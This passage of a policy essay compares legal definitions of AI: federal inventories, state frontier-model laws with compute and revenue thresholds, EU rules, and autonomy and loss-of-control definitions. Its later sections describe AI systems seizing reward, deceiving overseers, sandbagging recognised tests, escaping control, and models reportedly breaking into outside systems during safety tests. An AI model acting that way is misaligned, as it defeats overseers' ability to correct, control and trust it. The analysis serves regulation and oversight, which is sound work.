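The Netherlands Court of Audit, which is independent of the ministries it checks, did a similar count in 2024. It asked 70 Dutch government organisations about their AI, and they reported 433 systems, including experimental ones. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using. Only about 5% of the systems appeared in the government's public register of algorithms.

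The Dutch auditors also pointed out that organisations have an incentive to choose a lower risk class, because the AI Act sets stricter requirements for higher ones. American agencies have the same incentive under M-25-21. The Dutch review was more informative about missing assessments because the auditors asked about every system, whereas OMB let agencies skip the safeguard questions for systems they had not fully deployed or had not called high-impact.

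Neither government would know this much without a broad definition. If OMB had asked agencies to list only high-impact AI, the 110 uses they ruled out as high-impact would not have been listed, and nobody could have questioned the agencies' reasons.

### Exempting AI from state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI. The bill borrowed the definition of AI in 9401(3) and widened it. It defined an "AI system" as any software, hardware or tool that operated "in whole or in part" using AI. The ban also covered automated decision systems, which the bill defined as computational processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produce a score, classification or recommendation to materially influence or replace a human decision.

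A consumer advocate might want a definition roughly this broad in a law like Colorado's. In a ban on state laws, however, a broader definition weakens consumer protection because it stops states from regulating more systems as AI. The ban would have blocked New York City's audits of hiring software and Colorado's 2024 act, and the House had no federal rules ready to replace them.

Under the bill's exceptions, states could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to deploy, laws with criminal penalties, and general laws that treated AI the same as comparable software or methods. For example, an ordinary ban on hiring discrimination would have survived. A city rule requiring audits of hiring software probably would not have, unless the city also required audits of comparable selection methods that don't use AI, such as paper tests.

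That last exception would have encouraged legislatures to protect their rules by broadening them so that they were no longer specifically about AI. Companies would also have had a reason to describe their software as AI, because the ban shielded nothing else. A lender with a logistic regression scorecard could have argued in an American court that the scorecard was an automated decision system derived from statistical modelling. In Europe, the same lender would want to argue that logistic regression is too basic to be AI.

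Supporters reasonably argued for a broad definition, because states could regulate whatever a narrow ban left out and companies could still face fifty different sets of rules. But that argument assumes a national standard would replace the state rules. Without one, a broad ban leaves both harmless and dangerous systems free of AI-specific rules. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

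### The December 2025 order

Trump returned to the subject that December with an executive order against a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" (Federal Register, 2025). A president can't cancel state laws by order, so Trump's set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States on that list could lose some federal broadband money. Officials also had to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres or a state government's own use of AI.

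The order contains no definition of AI. Trump had used the 9401(3) definition in January, so omitting it was at least unusual. A definition matters less here than in the House bill, because officials choose particular laws to challenge instead of deciding which systems a ban covers. But without one, officials are free to decide what counts as a "State AI law".

The lack of a definition could matter for Colorado's 2026 law and California's privacy rules, because neither depends on whether a system counts as AI. A state could argue that such rules aren't AI laws, and federal officials could reply that the rules regulate much the same software as the laws Trump attacked. Without a definition, a state can't easily tell in advance whether its broadband money is at risk.

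### Renaming AI

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed executive order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in new letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. Trump had argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and had asked followers on social media to choose a replacement. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

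The order doesn't change which systems any existing law covers. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* explains that statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are until someone amends them separately. In the order, SI has the same meaning as AI in 9401(3).

The two names can still cause confusion. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects organisations to see "SI" in federal documents while statutes, state laws and contracts keep using "AI", and warns that the two terms may not always mean the same thing. For example, an agency's website may now describe its SI, as 9401(3) defines it, beside an inventory of AI uses it compiled under section 238(g). OMB could fix this by choosing one definition for both.

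Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a federal definition of SI for Congress to enact, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. The deadline was November 28. No proposal appears to have become public by early December 2026, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately.

### What the name could do to laws on superintelligence

"Superintelligence" already had a meaning, which *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (Jason Blazakis, Talking Points Memo, 2026) describes as the point at which machines "outthink the best human minds in nearly every field". People who worry about alignment risk use the word for the systems they fear most. The government now uses nearly the same term for software that sorts e-mail, and the OCC used the new term for its framework on banks' AI.

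Broad federal definitions of AI shouldn't weaken a state law that defines its own terms carefully. Suppose a state requires a licence to build superintelligence and defines that as a system that outperforms experts at most intellectual tasks. A court would apply the state's definition, however broadly federal agencies use the term AI. If the state left superintelligence undefined, a developer could cite the federal usage to argue that the law was too vague, or that it absurdly required a licence for a thermostat.

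Kratsios's proposal could have larger effects, depending on how broad its definition is. If Congress redefined AI to match the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence", laws that borrow the definition in 9401(3) would stop covering most of the software they cover today. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* predicts that any change would affect the research programmes and standards work that rely on the current definition. Redefining AI would be an awkward way to narrow a law, because legislators could do it without discussing the systems they were removing.

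If Congress instead kept the broad definition and changed only the name, courts might narrow the definition. Judges normally follow a statute's definition even when it differs from everyday speech, but not always. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors had used a law on chemical weapons against a woman who spread irritating chemicals on a rival's doorknob and mailbox. The chemicals met the statutory definition of a chemical weapon, but the Supreme Court rejected the prosecution, partly because nobody would ordinarily call them that. A lender could make a similar argument about a law on "Super Intelligence" that seemed to cover its scorecard. The argument would be weaker than in *Bond*, which also depended on the balance between federal and state power, and the lender could not make it at all if the law said "automated system".

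The name change may matter more in politics than in court. A legislator who proposes limits on superintelligence now has to explain that the bill doesn't cover everything the government calls Super Intelligence (SI). Opponents can accurately say that banks and hospitals already use SI every day.

### Sorting the five test systems

The last column concerns state laws that single out AI or automated decisions. General laws would have continued to apply.

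| System | AI under 9401(3)? | Shielded from state AI laws by the 2025 House bill? |
|---|---|---|
| A: interest spreadsheet | No | No |
| B: credit scorecard | Probably | Yes |
| C: rules-based payments agent | Unclear | Unclear |
| D: distilled agent | Yes | Yes |
| E: in-house frontier model | Yes | Probably, but arguable |

The spreadsheet calculates what a borrower owes, which is not a prediction, recommendation or decision.

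The scorecard fits the American definition more easily than the European one. An algorithm turned data on past loans into weights, which can fairly be described as building a model "through analysis in an automated manner", and no official guidance suggests that logistic regression is too basic. The House bill named statistical modelling, so the scorecard would have qualified for the exemption even if a court decided it was not AI.

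Like the thermostat, the payments agent makes decisions that affect the world, but people wrote its rules and it builds no model from data. Whether it counts as AI depends on how a court reads the second sentence of the definition.

The distilled agent is AI under any reading, regardless of its size, its maker's revenue or how its marketing describes it. If a federal agency used it to write code, the agency could report it and other coding tools as a group, unless the use was high-impact.

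The in-house frontier model also counts as AI, because the statutory definition doesn't depend on whether a developer releases or sells a system. The House bill applied to systems that had entered interstate commerce, so a state might have argued that it could still regulate a model that had never left its developer's computers. The developer would probably have replied that its cloud servers and researchers were spread across several states. Section 9401(3) covers this model as clearly as it covers a chatbot, but doesn't require the developer to test it, report it or tell anyone that it exists.

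## Frontier-model laws: defining the target by training compute and company size

Federal definitions of AI cover a wide range of software but impose few duties on the companies that make it. California, New York and Illinois regulate far fewer systems but require more of their developers. Their laws cover only general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and put most of the duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations and lets developers argue that a model above it is less capable than its training compute would indicate. Both thresholds measure training compute, which is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

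### What the laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA, a foundation model must learn from a broad data set, produce general output and be adaptable to many tasks. The law therefore does not cover a weather-forecasting model, however much computing power its training used.

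New York started with a different definition but adopted California's almost word for word in March 2026 through *S. 8828* (New York State Senate). Illinois followed in July with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that SB 315 uses the same training compute and company size thresholds, and that the New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as going significantly further than California and New York.

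The California and New York laws define two classes of developer. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

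| | The three states | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Company size | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No minimum |
| Can a developer contest the result? | Not by arguing that the model is weak | Yes, by showing that it is less capable than the most advanced models |
| Can officials add a model below the line? | No | Yes |
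| Who can move the line? | The legislature | The European Commission |

The EU uses a compute threshold to separate general-purpose models with "systemic risk" from the rest, which have lighter duties such as documentation. Exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, so a developer whose large training run produced a weak model because of poor data could ask the Commission to exempt it. The Commission can also designate a capable model that took less compute, and no American state gave its officials a similar power.

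### Counting the operations

A short formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

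Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to exceed the American threshold of 10^26.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above EU line? | Above US line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
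| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai, 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | No | No |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. An official who put the larger number into the formula would get about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model was above the EU threshold.

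DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests it ran, with less than a tenth of the training compute. Because the EU bases its presumption of systemic risk on training compute, it presumes that Llama 3.1 405B poses such a risk but would have to designate V3 individually.

The formula works for these models because their developers published the parameter and token counts. Most leading American developers publish neither, so outsiders have to guess training compute from things like the number of chips a company owns. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that governments also rely on developers' own figures, and that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check them.

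*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites New York City's hiring law as a warning that a rule can fail if regulated companies alone determine whether they are in scope. The problem is probably smaller for frontier models than for hiring software, because so few companies can afford to exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose an advanced chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Then 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A company spending that much is hard to overlook, but an official could still struggle to tell whether it used 9 × 10^25 operations or 1.1 × 10^26.

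### Training that comes later

Developers keep training a model after the first run, for example by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. California counts this later training toward the compute total. If the first run takes 8 × 10^25 operations and the later training takes 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns that later training could push a model over the threshold.

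Applying the definitions is more complicated when a different company does the later training. Suppose a startup takes a freely available model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^24 of its own. The result is still a frontier model because the count includes the original run. But under California's wording, the startup is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to exceed the threshold, and it has used only about 1% of that amount. The startup could remove the model's safeguards without owing the state a report on the altered version, and the original developer didn't make that version.

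The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* distinguishes less clearly between the startup's own computing and the total, so a startup there might want legal advice before assuming it has no duties.

Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that, so almost nobody who adapts a large model will qualify. The threshold protects small companies from duties they could hardly meet, but it also excludes anyone who makes a model much more dangerous with very little compute. When the original developer does the later training, the Commission counts all of it toward the model's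 total.

### Too many models

The Biden administration set a threshold of 10^26 operations in an executive order in October 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The center cites projections by Epoch AI, a research group, that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Epoch had counted more than 30 models above the EU's lower threshold by mid-2025.

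A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because developers keep using more compute. Ansari reports that the compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every six months, which means it grows tenfold in about 20 months. Ansari also reports a proposal by another group of researchers to raise the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10^26, and review it periodically. Raising it only once would offset less than two years of growth.

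In the American states, this matters less than the projections suggest. One company may make several of the two hundred models, and a large developer needs only one framework for all its frontier models. The extra work for each new model is mostly a report, which can be the "system card" that many developers already publish. A smaller company above the compute threshold has the lighter duties. California's law could therefore cover many ordinary models in 2030 without creating much extra work for any developer.

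Over-inclusion would cost more in the EU, where a small company that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP has the full systemic-risk duties unless it rebuts the presumption. It would also cost more in Illinois if auditors have to examine a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier.

### Capable models below the line

Models below the threshold are a bigger problem for safety. In SB 53, California's legislators found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might require another law. Three developments make that more likely.

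Distillation is the simplest way for a capable model to stay under a compute threshold. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that major companies routinely distil their own most advanced models into versions that are cheaper to run, such as Google's Gemini Flash series. A compute threshold counts only the training of the smaller "student" model, not the much larger training run of the "teacher" model it learned from.

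Better algorithms have a similar effect without needing a teacher. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of skill halves every year. A capability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026, twice the American threshold, would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2029, a quarter of the threshold. The industry group AI Alliance (2025) used this trend to argue that New York's bill was already obsolete. But the largest developers also use better algorithms, and they usually train stronger models with the saved compute instead of shrinking their training runs. A compute threshold can therefore still identify most leading developers, even as it misses more and more models that would have been at the frontier a few years earlier.

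A developer can also make a model more capable by giving it more computing power when it answers. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem one time in ten, and a test can identify which attempts worked. In 30 independent attempts, the model has about a 96% chance of solving the problem at least once. None of that computing counts towards the training total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers once might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, but the direction is well established. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model.

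Ansari still considers training compute a useful first screen. That seems right, since a model above the compute threshold is very likely to be capable, though one below it may be too.

### Why New York dropped distilled models

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, also covered models distilled from frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 removed this clause.

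Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that the clause was meant for companies like China's DeepSeek, and quotes an anonymous source who complained that dropping it "let China off the hook". PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both accused DeepSeek of distilling their models.

But the clause probably wouldn't have covered the DeepSeek model that made the company famous. An early version of the bill from the New York State Senate required the teacher to be a frontier model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the signed version also required the student to come from such a model. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, two months before the first model passed that threshold. The Act's duties also applied only to "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million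 in total on computing for frontier models. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, so it would have needed about 18 runs at that cost to qualify.

Critics overstated the RAISE Act's reach. The law firm BurgherGray's *New York’s RAISE Act* (2026) warned that a startup with $30 million in capital would face the full set of duties after spending $5 million on distillation. The startup's model would have met the definition of a frontier model, but the duties applied only to companies that had spent $100 million on computing, which a company with $30 million could hardly have done. The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York’s Tech Economy* made a better objection, that spending counted toward the $100 million over a company's whole life. Even so, a startup spending $5 million on each distilled model would have had to train about 20 of them to reach the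 threshold.

No official seems to have given a reason for removing the distillation clause. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill as a whole imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The clause fits that complaint, since the early print defined a distilled model as one with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to its teacher without specifying how similar they had to be.

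The clause most likely disappeared because the governor replaced the text around it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that her draft crossed out the original text and replaced it with nearly verbatim language from California, which had never covered distilled models. Lobbying may have encouraged the change. The AI Alliance had argued that open-source developers couldn't foresee the risks of every smaller model that others distilled from theirs. But Lapowsky's sources said that even New York's technology lobby had preferred some of the original wording, so the governor doesn't seem to have addressed the industry's objections clause by clause.

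A future version would also have to address how to prove that a developer trained on a rival's outputs. The internet contains so much chatbot-written text that a developer can do this unintentionally, and one that does it deliberately has little reason to keep records. The EU's 2025 guidelines count the computing a developer uses to generate private training data, but this adds little to the total. Suppose a teacher using 400 billion parameters writes one trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token. That takes 8 × 10^23 operations, and training a student with 30 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens takes another 1.8 × 10^24. The total is about a quarter of the EU threshold, and would exceed it only if the Commission also counted the teacher's own training.

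### Compliance so far

The largest developers have mostly published what California requires. Anthropic released a compliance framework in December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024, and California's legislators noted that this was already industry practice among the major developers. These documents are therefore weak evidence of what the definition achieved. The law's main contribution is that a large developer now risks a penalty if it drops or ignores its framework.

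An early public dispute was about what the law required of a company, not whether the law covered it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disagreed with that reading of the framework. A company that size would have had difficulty arguing that the law did not cover it.

In the EU, developers must notify the Commission directly within two weeks of learning that a model has exceeded the compute threshold or will exceed it. The best public indication of which companies accept the rules is therefore the list of those that signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The rules also cover models from companies that didn't sign,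 including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which exceeds the threshold. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

New York will make it easier to check which companies its frontier-model law covers. From 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state, and Cooley notes that the regulator must publish a list of the companies that file. New York City's hiring law has no such list. Outsiders could compare the state's list with their own estimates of which companies are covered and ask why one is missing.

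Companies have less reason to avoid these laws than the ones on banking or hiring. A developer that planned to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations could stay below the threshold by training for slightly less time, with little loss of performance. But it would avoid only having to produce some reports and perhaps a framework, which cost very little compared with a $140 million training run. Companies could have more reason to stay below the threshold if legislators attach heavier duties to it, such as a licence or a ban on release.

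### Regulating the company instead

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that frontier AI laws should cover the few companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, rather than individual models. Training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to a single model's capabilities, while a company that spends billions of dollars a year on frontier research is likely to have some system with dangerous capabilities. Many important precautions also concern the whole company, such as how well it protects its secrets and whether employees can report problems.

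Under this approach, an official wouldn't have to decide whether a modified model is new or how to count synthetic data. Spending is also easier to verify than training compute, because accountants already audit it.

The revenue threshold in the state laws is a partial version of this idea, but revenue is a poor measure of research. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If it trained a frontier model, it would have only the lighter duties. Revenue also lags, so a developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not become "large" until January 2028.

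The next table applies four tests to four invented developers. The spending test uses an invented threshold of $1 billion a year on AI research.

| Developer | Compute above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | California's heavier duties | Research spending above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Well-funded laboratory with no product | Yes | No | No | Yes |
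| Supermarket chain with a small chatbot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Startup with a strong distilled model | No | No | No | No |

California imposes its heavier duties only on developers with both high compute and high revenue. As one would expect from Schuett's analysis, requiring both avoids over-inclusion but exempts more developers from those duties than either test would alone. The spending test covers AI laboratories while still excluding companies such as supermarkets.

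None of the four tests covers the startup, which is the main objection to regulating companies. As dangerous capabilities get cheaper to develop, a small company is more likely to have them, and a rule based on spending would miss it by design. A spending test could also cover too much, since a carmaker might spend billions on self-driving software that has little to do with general-purpose AI. A company could also avoid coverage by moving research to a partner it doesn't control. California counts the revenue of affiliates only if they are under common control.

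Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach seems better than the revenue line for the next few years, while the most capable models still come from a few very rich companies, but it would be a weak basis for a law meant to last much longer. Bommasani and colleagues recommend matching the threshold to the law's purpose, using size limits to protect small companies and test results to address particular dangerous abilities. A law meant to do both may need the two kinds of threshold together.

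### A definition that keeps up

The Center for Data Innovation instead wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a definition based on the capabilities these laws are meant to address, and to update it regularly in consultation with industry. The laws would then cover the startup's distilled model if it was dangerous enough, and exempt a weak model even if its training used more than 10^26 operations.

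Existing laws have weaker ways of updating their thresholds. The European Commission can change the EU AI Act's threshold without a new law, and the Act expressly allows it to consider more efficient algorithms and hardware. California's yearly review of its definitions, first due by January 1, 2027, produces only recommendations, which the legislature can ignore. A bipartisan draft bill in the House of Representatives would copy California's threshold into federal law.

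A capability-based definition would be much harder to apply. It could not trigger duties that should begin during training, because there would be no finished model to test. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. A model that fails a hacking test on its own may pass with better tools or more attempts, so a developer could try to stay out of scope by testing less thoroughly. In tests for alignment-relevant risk, a model might also recognise the test and deliberately do badly. A federal centre could run its own tests, but it would need access to every model that might qualify, including those that small or foreign companies never volunteered.

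These objections apply mostly to using capability as the only test. A better design would keep compute or research spending as an early trigger and let the federal centre add models that prove dangerous despite falling below the threshold. The EU already does something close to this, but its version depends on the Commission noticing such models, and a small developer with a strong distilled model has little reason to announce it.

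### Sorting the five test systems

| System | Frontier model in California, New York or Illinois? | Systemic-risk model in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| A: interest spreadsheet | No | No |
| B: credit scorecard | No | No |
| C: rules-based payments agent | No | No |
| D: distilled agent | Probably not | Probably not, unless the Commission designates it |
| E: in-house frontier model | Yes, if above 10^26 operations | Above the line, but unclear if never released |

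The spreadsheet, the scorecard and the payments agent are far outside these laws because none is a general-purpose model. A lender could train the scorecard on a laptop in seconds. These are the only laws so far that exclude all three without difficult arguments about what words like "infers" or "complex" mean.

The distilled agent falls below both thresholds if its developer used a small fraction of the teacher's compute. New York's original clause could have made it a frontier model, but its developer would have had duties only after spending more than $100 million. In the EU, the agent would probably still count as an ordinary general-purpose model, so its developer would have to document it but not assess systemic risks. If the same developer made both the agent and the teacher, it would already have a framework under California law, but the framework would only have to cover the teacher.

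These laws best fit frontier models that developers use in-house. The American state laws cover such a model as soon as its developer starts a training run intended to exceed the compute threshold, and California and New York also require large developers to assess the risks of using these models internally. The heavier duties depend on the developer's revenue in the previous year, so the same model could have a published risk framework at one company and none at another.

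## Definitions aimed at autonomy and loss of control

Compute and revenue thresholds identify large models and rich companies, but a large model from a rich company can still always follow instructions. Some laws and proposals therefore try to define the danger directly, in terms of long-term planning, loss of control or superintelligence. These definitions had their first serious test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during safety tests. Of the three state frontier-model laws, only California's was then in force, and it probably didn't require either company to report the break-ins.

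### Banning long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines a "long-term planning agent" as an algorithm designed to make plans and to choose the one it expects to best serve a given goal over a long period.

A company might use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior, to train an agent that tries to collect as much reward as it can over a year. People control the reward and sometimes withhold it, so an agent that plans far enough ahead might expect to collect more by taking control of the reward than by doing its work. If the agent planned only ten minutes ahead, it would not have time to benefit from taking control. Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planners generally have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, however developers train them.

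They also think testing is unlikely to reveal the problem, because an agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until it is over. Giving the agent a real chance to escape would be dangerous, but a test without one may reveal little. So instead of waiting for a bad test result, regulators would bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents at all.

Cohen and colleagues propose that regulators decide which long-term planners are too capable by estimating the computing power and other resources needed to build a dangerous one. Regulators would then treat any long-term planner built with that much as dangerous. Compute is a stand-in for capability here too, but only among systems that already count as long-term planners. Cohen and colleagues also want mandatory reporting and controls on production, so that officials would know who holds the models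 and machines that someone could turn into a dangerous agent.

The definition leaves out software that only imitates people, even people who make long plans, but includes software that imitates a trained long-term planner. It would therefore cover many distilled models that compute thresholds miss. The definition is harder to apply to today's leading models, which first learn to imitate human text and then go through reinforcement learning on tasks that can take hours. Someone would have to decide how much of that later training makes a model count as a long-term planner.

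Because the proposal is a ban, a developer whose harmless system was wrongly covered would lose the product, rather than just having to fill in some forms as under a reporting rule.

### Measuring autonomy

Planning ability is hard to measure precisely enough for a law. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, rates them by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks they can finish. The result depends heavily on the success rate required. Suppose a model finishes half of all eight-hour tasks and is equally likely to go wrong at any moment. It would then finish 80% of tasks that take about two and a half hours, and 99% of tasks that take seven minutes. A law on agents that can work alone "for a day" would cover this model if it required a 50% success rate, but not if it required 80%.

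Companies and outsiders already disagree about autonomy, which was partly at issue when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant the safeguards for models that combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work alone for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. OpenAI had an advantage in the dispute because it had written the rule, run the tests and interpreted the wording.

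General-purpose models also tend to become agents only when someone connects them to tools. A developer may sell a model that answers questions, and a customer may then give it an e-mail account and let it run in a loop. The European Commission says that EU law has no definition of "AI agent", and that an agent typically combines a general-purpose model with an interface. Cohen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by looking at how developers design the algorithm. Connecting tools later wouldn't change its classification, even though a planner with no tools can do much less harm than one that controls a bank account.

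The IBM researcher Takayuki Osogami would instead regulate agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Osogami's paper, *Position* (2025), also argues that compute is a poor measure when a model gets much of its ability from thinking longer before it answers. An official can check action sequences by reading an agent's log and counting the steps between human approvals. Although a company could shorten the count by having an employee click "approve" every fifty steps, counting steps is still easier than deciding whether software "plans".

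### "Catastrophic risk" in California

California's SB 53 defines the harm it wants to prevent instead of a type of agent. Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

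- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The last item, evading control, comes close to alignment-relevant risk, though the law doesn't define it. The definition also covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a risk can count even if nobody outside the company uses the model.

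Large developers must describe in their published frameworks how they manage risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Developers must publish a report on each new model only when they "deploy" it, which means making it available to a third party for purposes other than development or evaluation, so a model used only inside the company needs no public report.

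The size of the harm matters more when something has already gone wrong. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm:

- Someone steals, alters or gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.

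The fourth kind covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if no injury or damage results. The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Suppose a model escapes and costs 15 companies $200,000 each. The total of $3 million is 0.3% of the $1 billion threshold. If nobody gets hurt, the developer has to report the escape only if the model was deceptive in this particular way. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), New York and Illinois define reportable incidents identically.

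### "Loss of control" in Europe

The EU's code of practice defines loss of control more broadly, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whether or not anyone dies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists loss of control among the four risks that developers must always assess, along with hacking, weapons and harmful manipulation.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also covers models before release. Companies that sign it agree to manage risks from the models they are developing, selling or using. They run lighter evaluations at points they choose, such as when training compute reaches a certain amount, and at a minimum must do a full assessment before a model goes on the market. A developer that never plans a release could therefore go a long time without a full assessment.

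The code is voluntary, and the AI Act behind it is less clear about unreleased models. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can count as on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses are an exception, unless the model has systemic risk. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive AI, reads the Act's exemption for early research and development as covering the time before any deployment, internal or external, but says some uncertainty remains about general-purpose models.

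Suppose a developer finishes training a very large model in March, tests it until May, and starts letting its own engineers use it to write code in June. On this reading, the Act does not cover the model until June, and arguably covers it after that. California's law covers the model from the day training starts.

Neither text explains how an inspector would recognise a loss of control, a criticism that *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) makes of both. The paper describes loss of control inside a company as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system. An inspector could check at least some of these abilities. For instance, a regulator could order a developer to stop every copy of an agent and time how long it takes. This drill would test the company as well as the model, and it wouldn't depend on the model's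 intentions.

### A classified threshold, and a bill on superintelligence

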